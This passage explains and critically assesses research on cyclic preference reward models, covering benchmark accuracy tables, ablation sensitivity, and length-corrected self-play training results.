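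Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, a paper from May 2026, identify a weakness in this approach. With only two numbers per response, no response can beat every member of a cycle. The arrows of the cycle go all the way around the circle, but a response beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it. Longer lists help, but no fixed length is enough for every cycle. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model therefore adds an ordinary score:

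log odds = (rᵢ − rⱼ) + cyclic part.

A response with a high enough r can now beat all the others, however they are arranged. In tests on constructed data with one dominant response and a cycle of three others, this model learned faster and reached higher accuracy than the General Preference Model.

The more realistic tests use two standard benchmarks, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, using the best version of each model:

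| Benchmark and base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid Reward-Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | 74.85 | 82.29 | – |
| RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 90.56 | 91.90 | – |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

None of these gains requires cycles. RewardBench tests whether a model picks the better of two responses, and RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether it picks the correct response out of four. A model that gives each response a single score could get every such question right by scoring that response highest. Allowing cycles might help indirectly, if it keeps inconsistent training data from distorting the scores. But the new models also have more outputs and adjust their weights to each prompt, which could help without any cycles. The largest gain was 7.44 points with the smaller base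 model, and it fell to 1.34 points with the larger one.

The results of Huang and colleagues also depend on details of the design. They removed one feature at a time, such as the limit on the size of the scores. With Llama, the resulting versions scored between 69.98% and 71.25%, a range of 1.27 points, which is wider than the complete model's 0.85-point lead over Bradley–Terry. Two of these versions beat the complete model. With Gemma, the range was 0.75 points, less than the complete model's 1.23-point lead over the best rival.

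The cyclic part also works partly as a score. To separate it from the ordinary score, the lists of numbers should average to zero over all responses, but in the trained Gemma model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). As a result, a response's average result against all the others in the cyclic part is generally not zero. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this part may capture some transitive preferences.

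Training language models with these preference models has given mixed results. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model compares answers, Zhang and colleagues' method had a higher win rate than Bradley–Terry in all 12 comparisons. But its answers were longer, and after a correction for length it had a lower win rate in 10 of the 12. Much of its advantage may therefore have come from the judge's preference for longer answers.

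Huang and colleagues did better on the corrected measure with a new training method, Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization, which changes the weights of the preference model's ordinary score and cyclic part from round to round. In round t, it multiplies the ordinary score by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t, so the cyclic part has no weight in the first round and a weight of only 0.42 in the third, when the ordinary score has a weight of 1.58. With preference models based on Gemma, the method reached a corrected win rate of 44.75%, 1.75 points higher than with fixed weights. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, it won 46.8% of comparisons, against 40.9% for standard self-play with Bradley–Terry.
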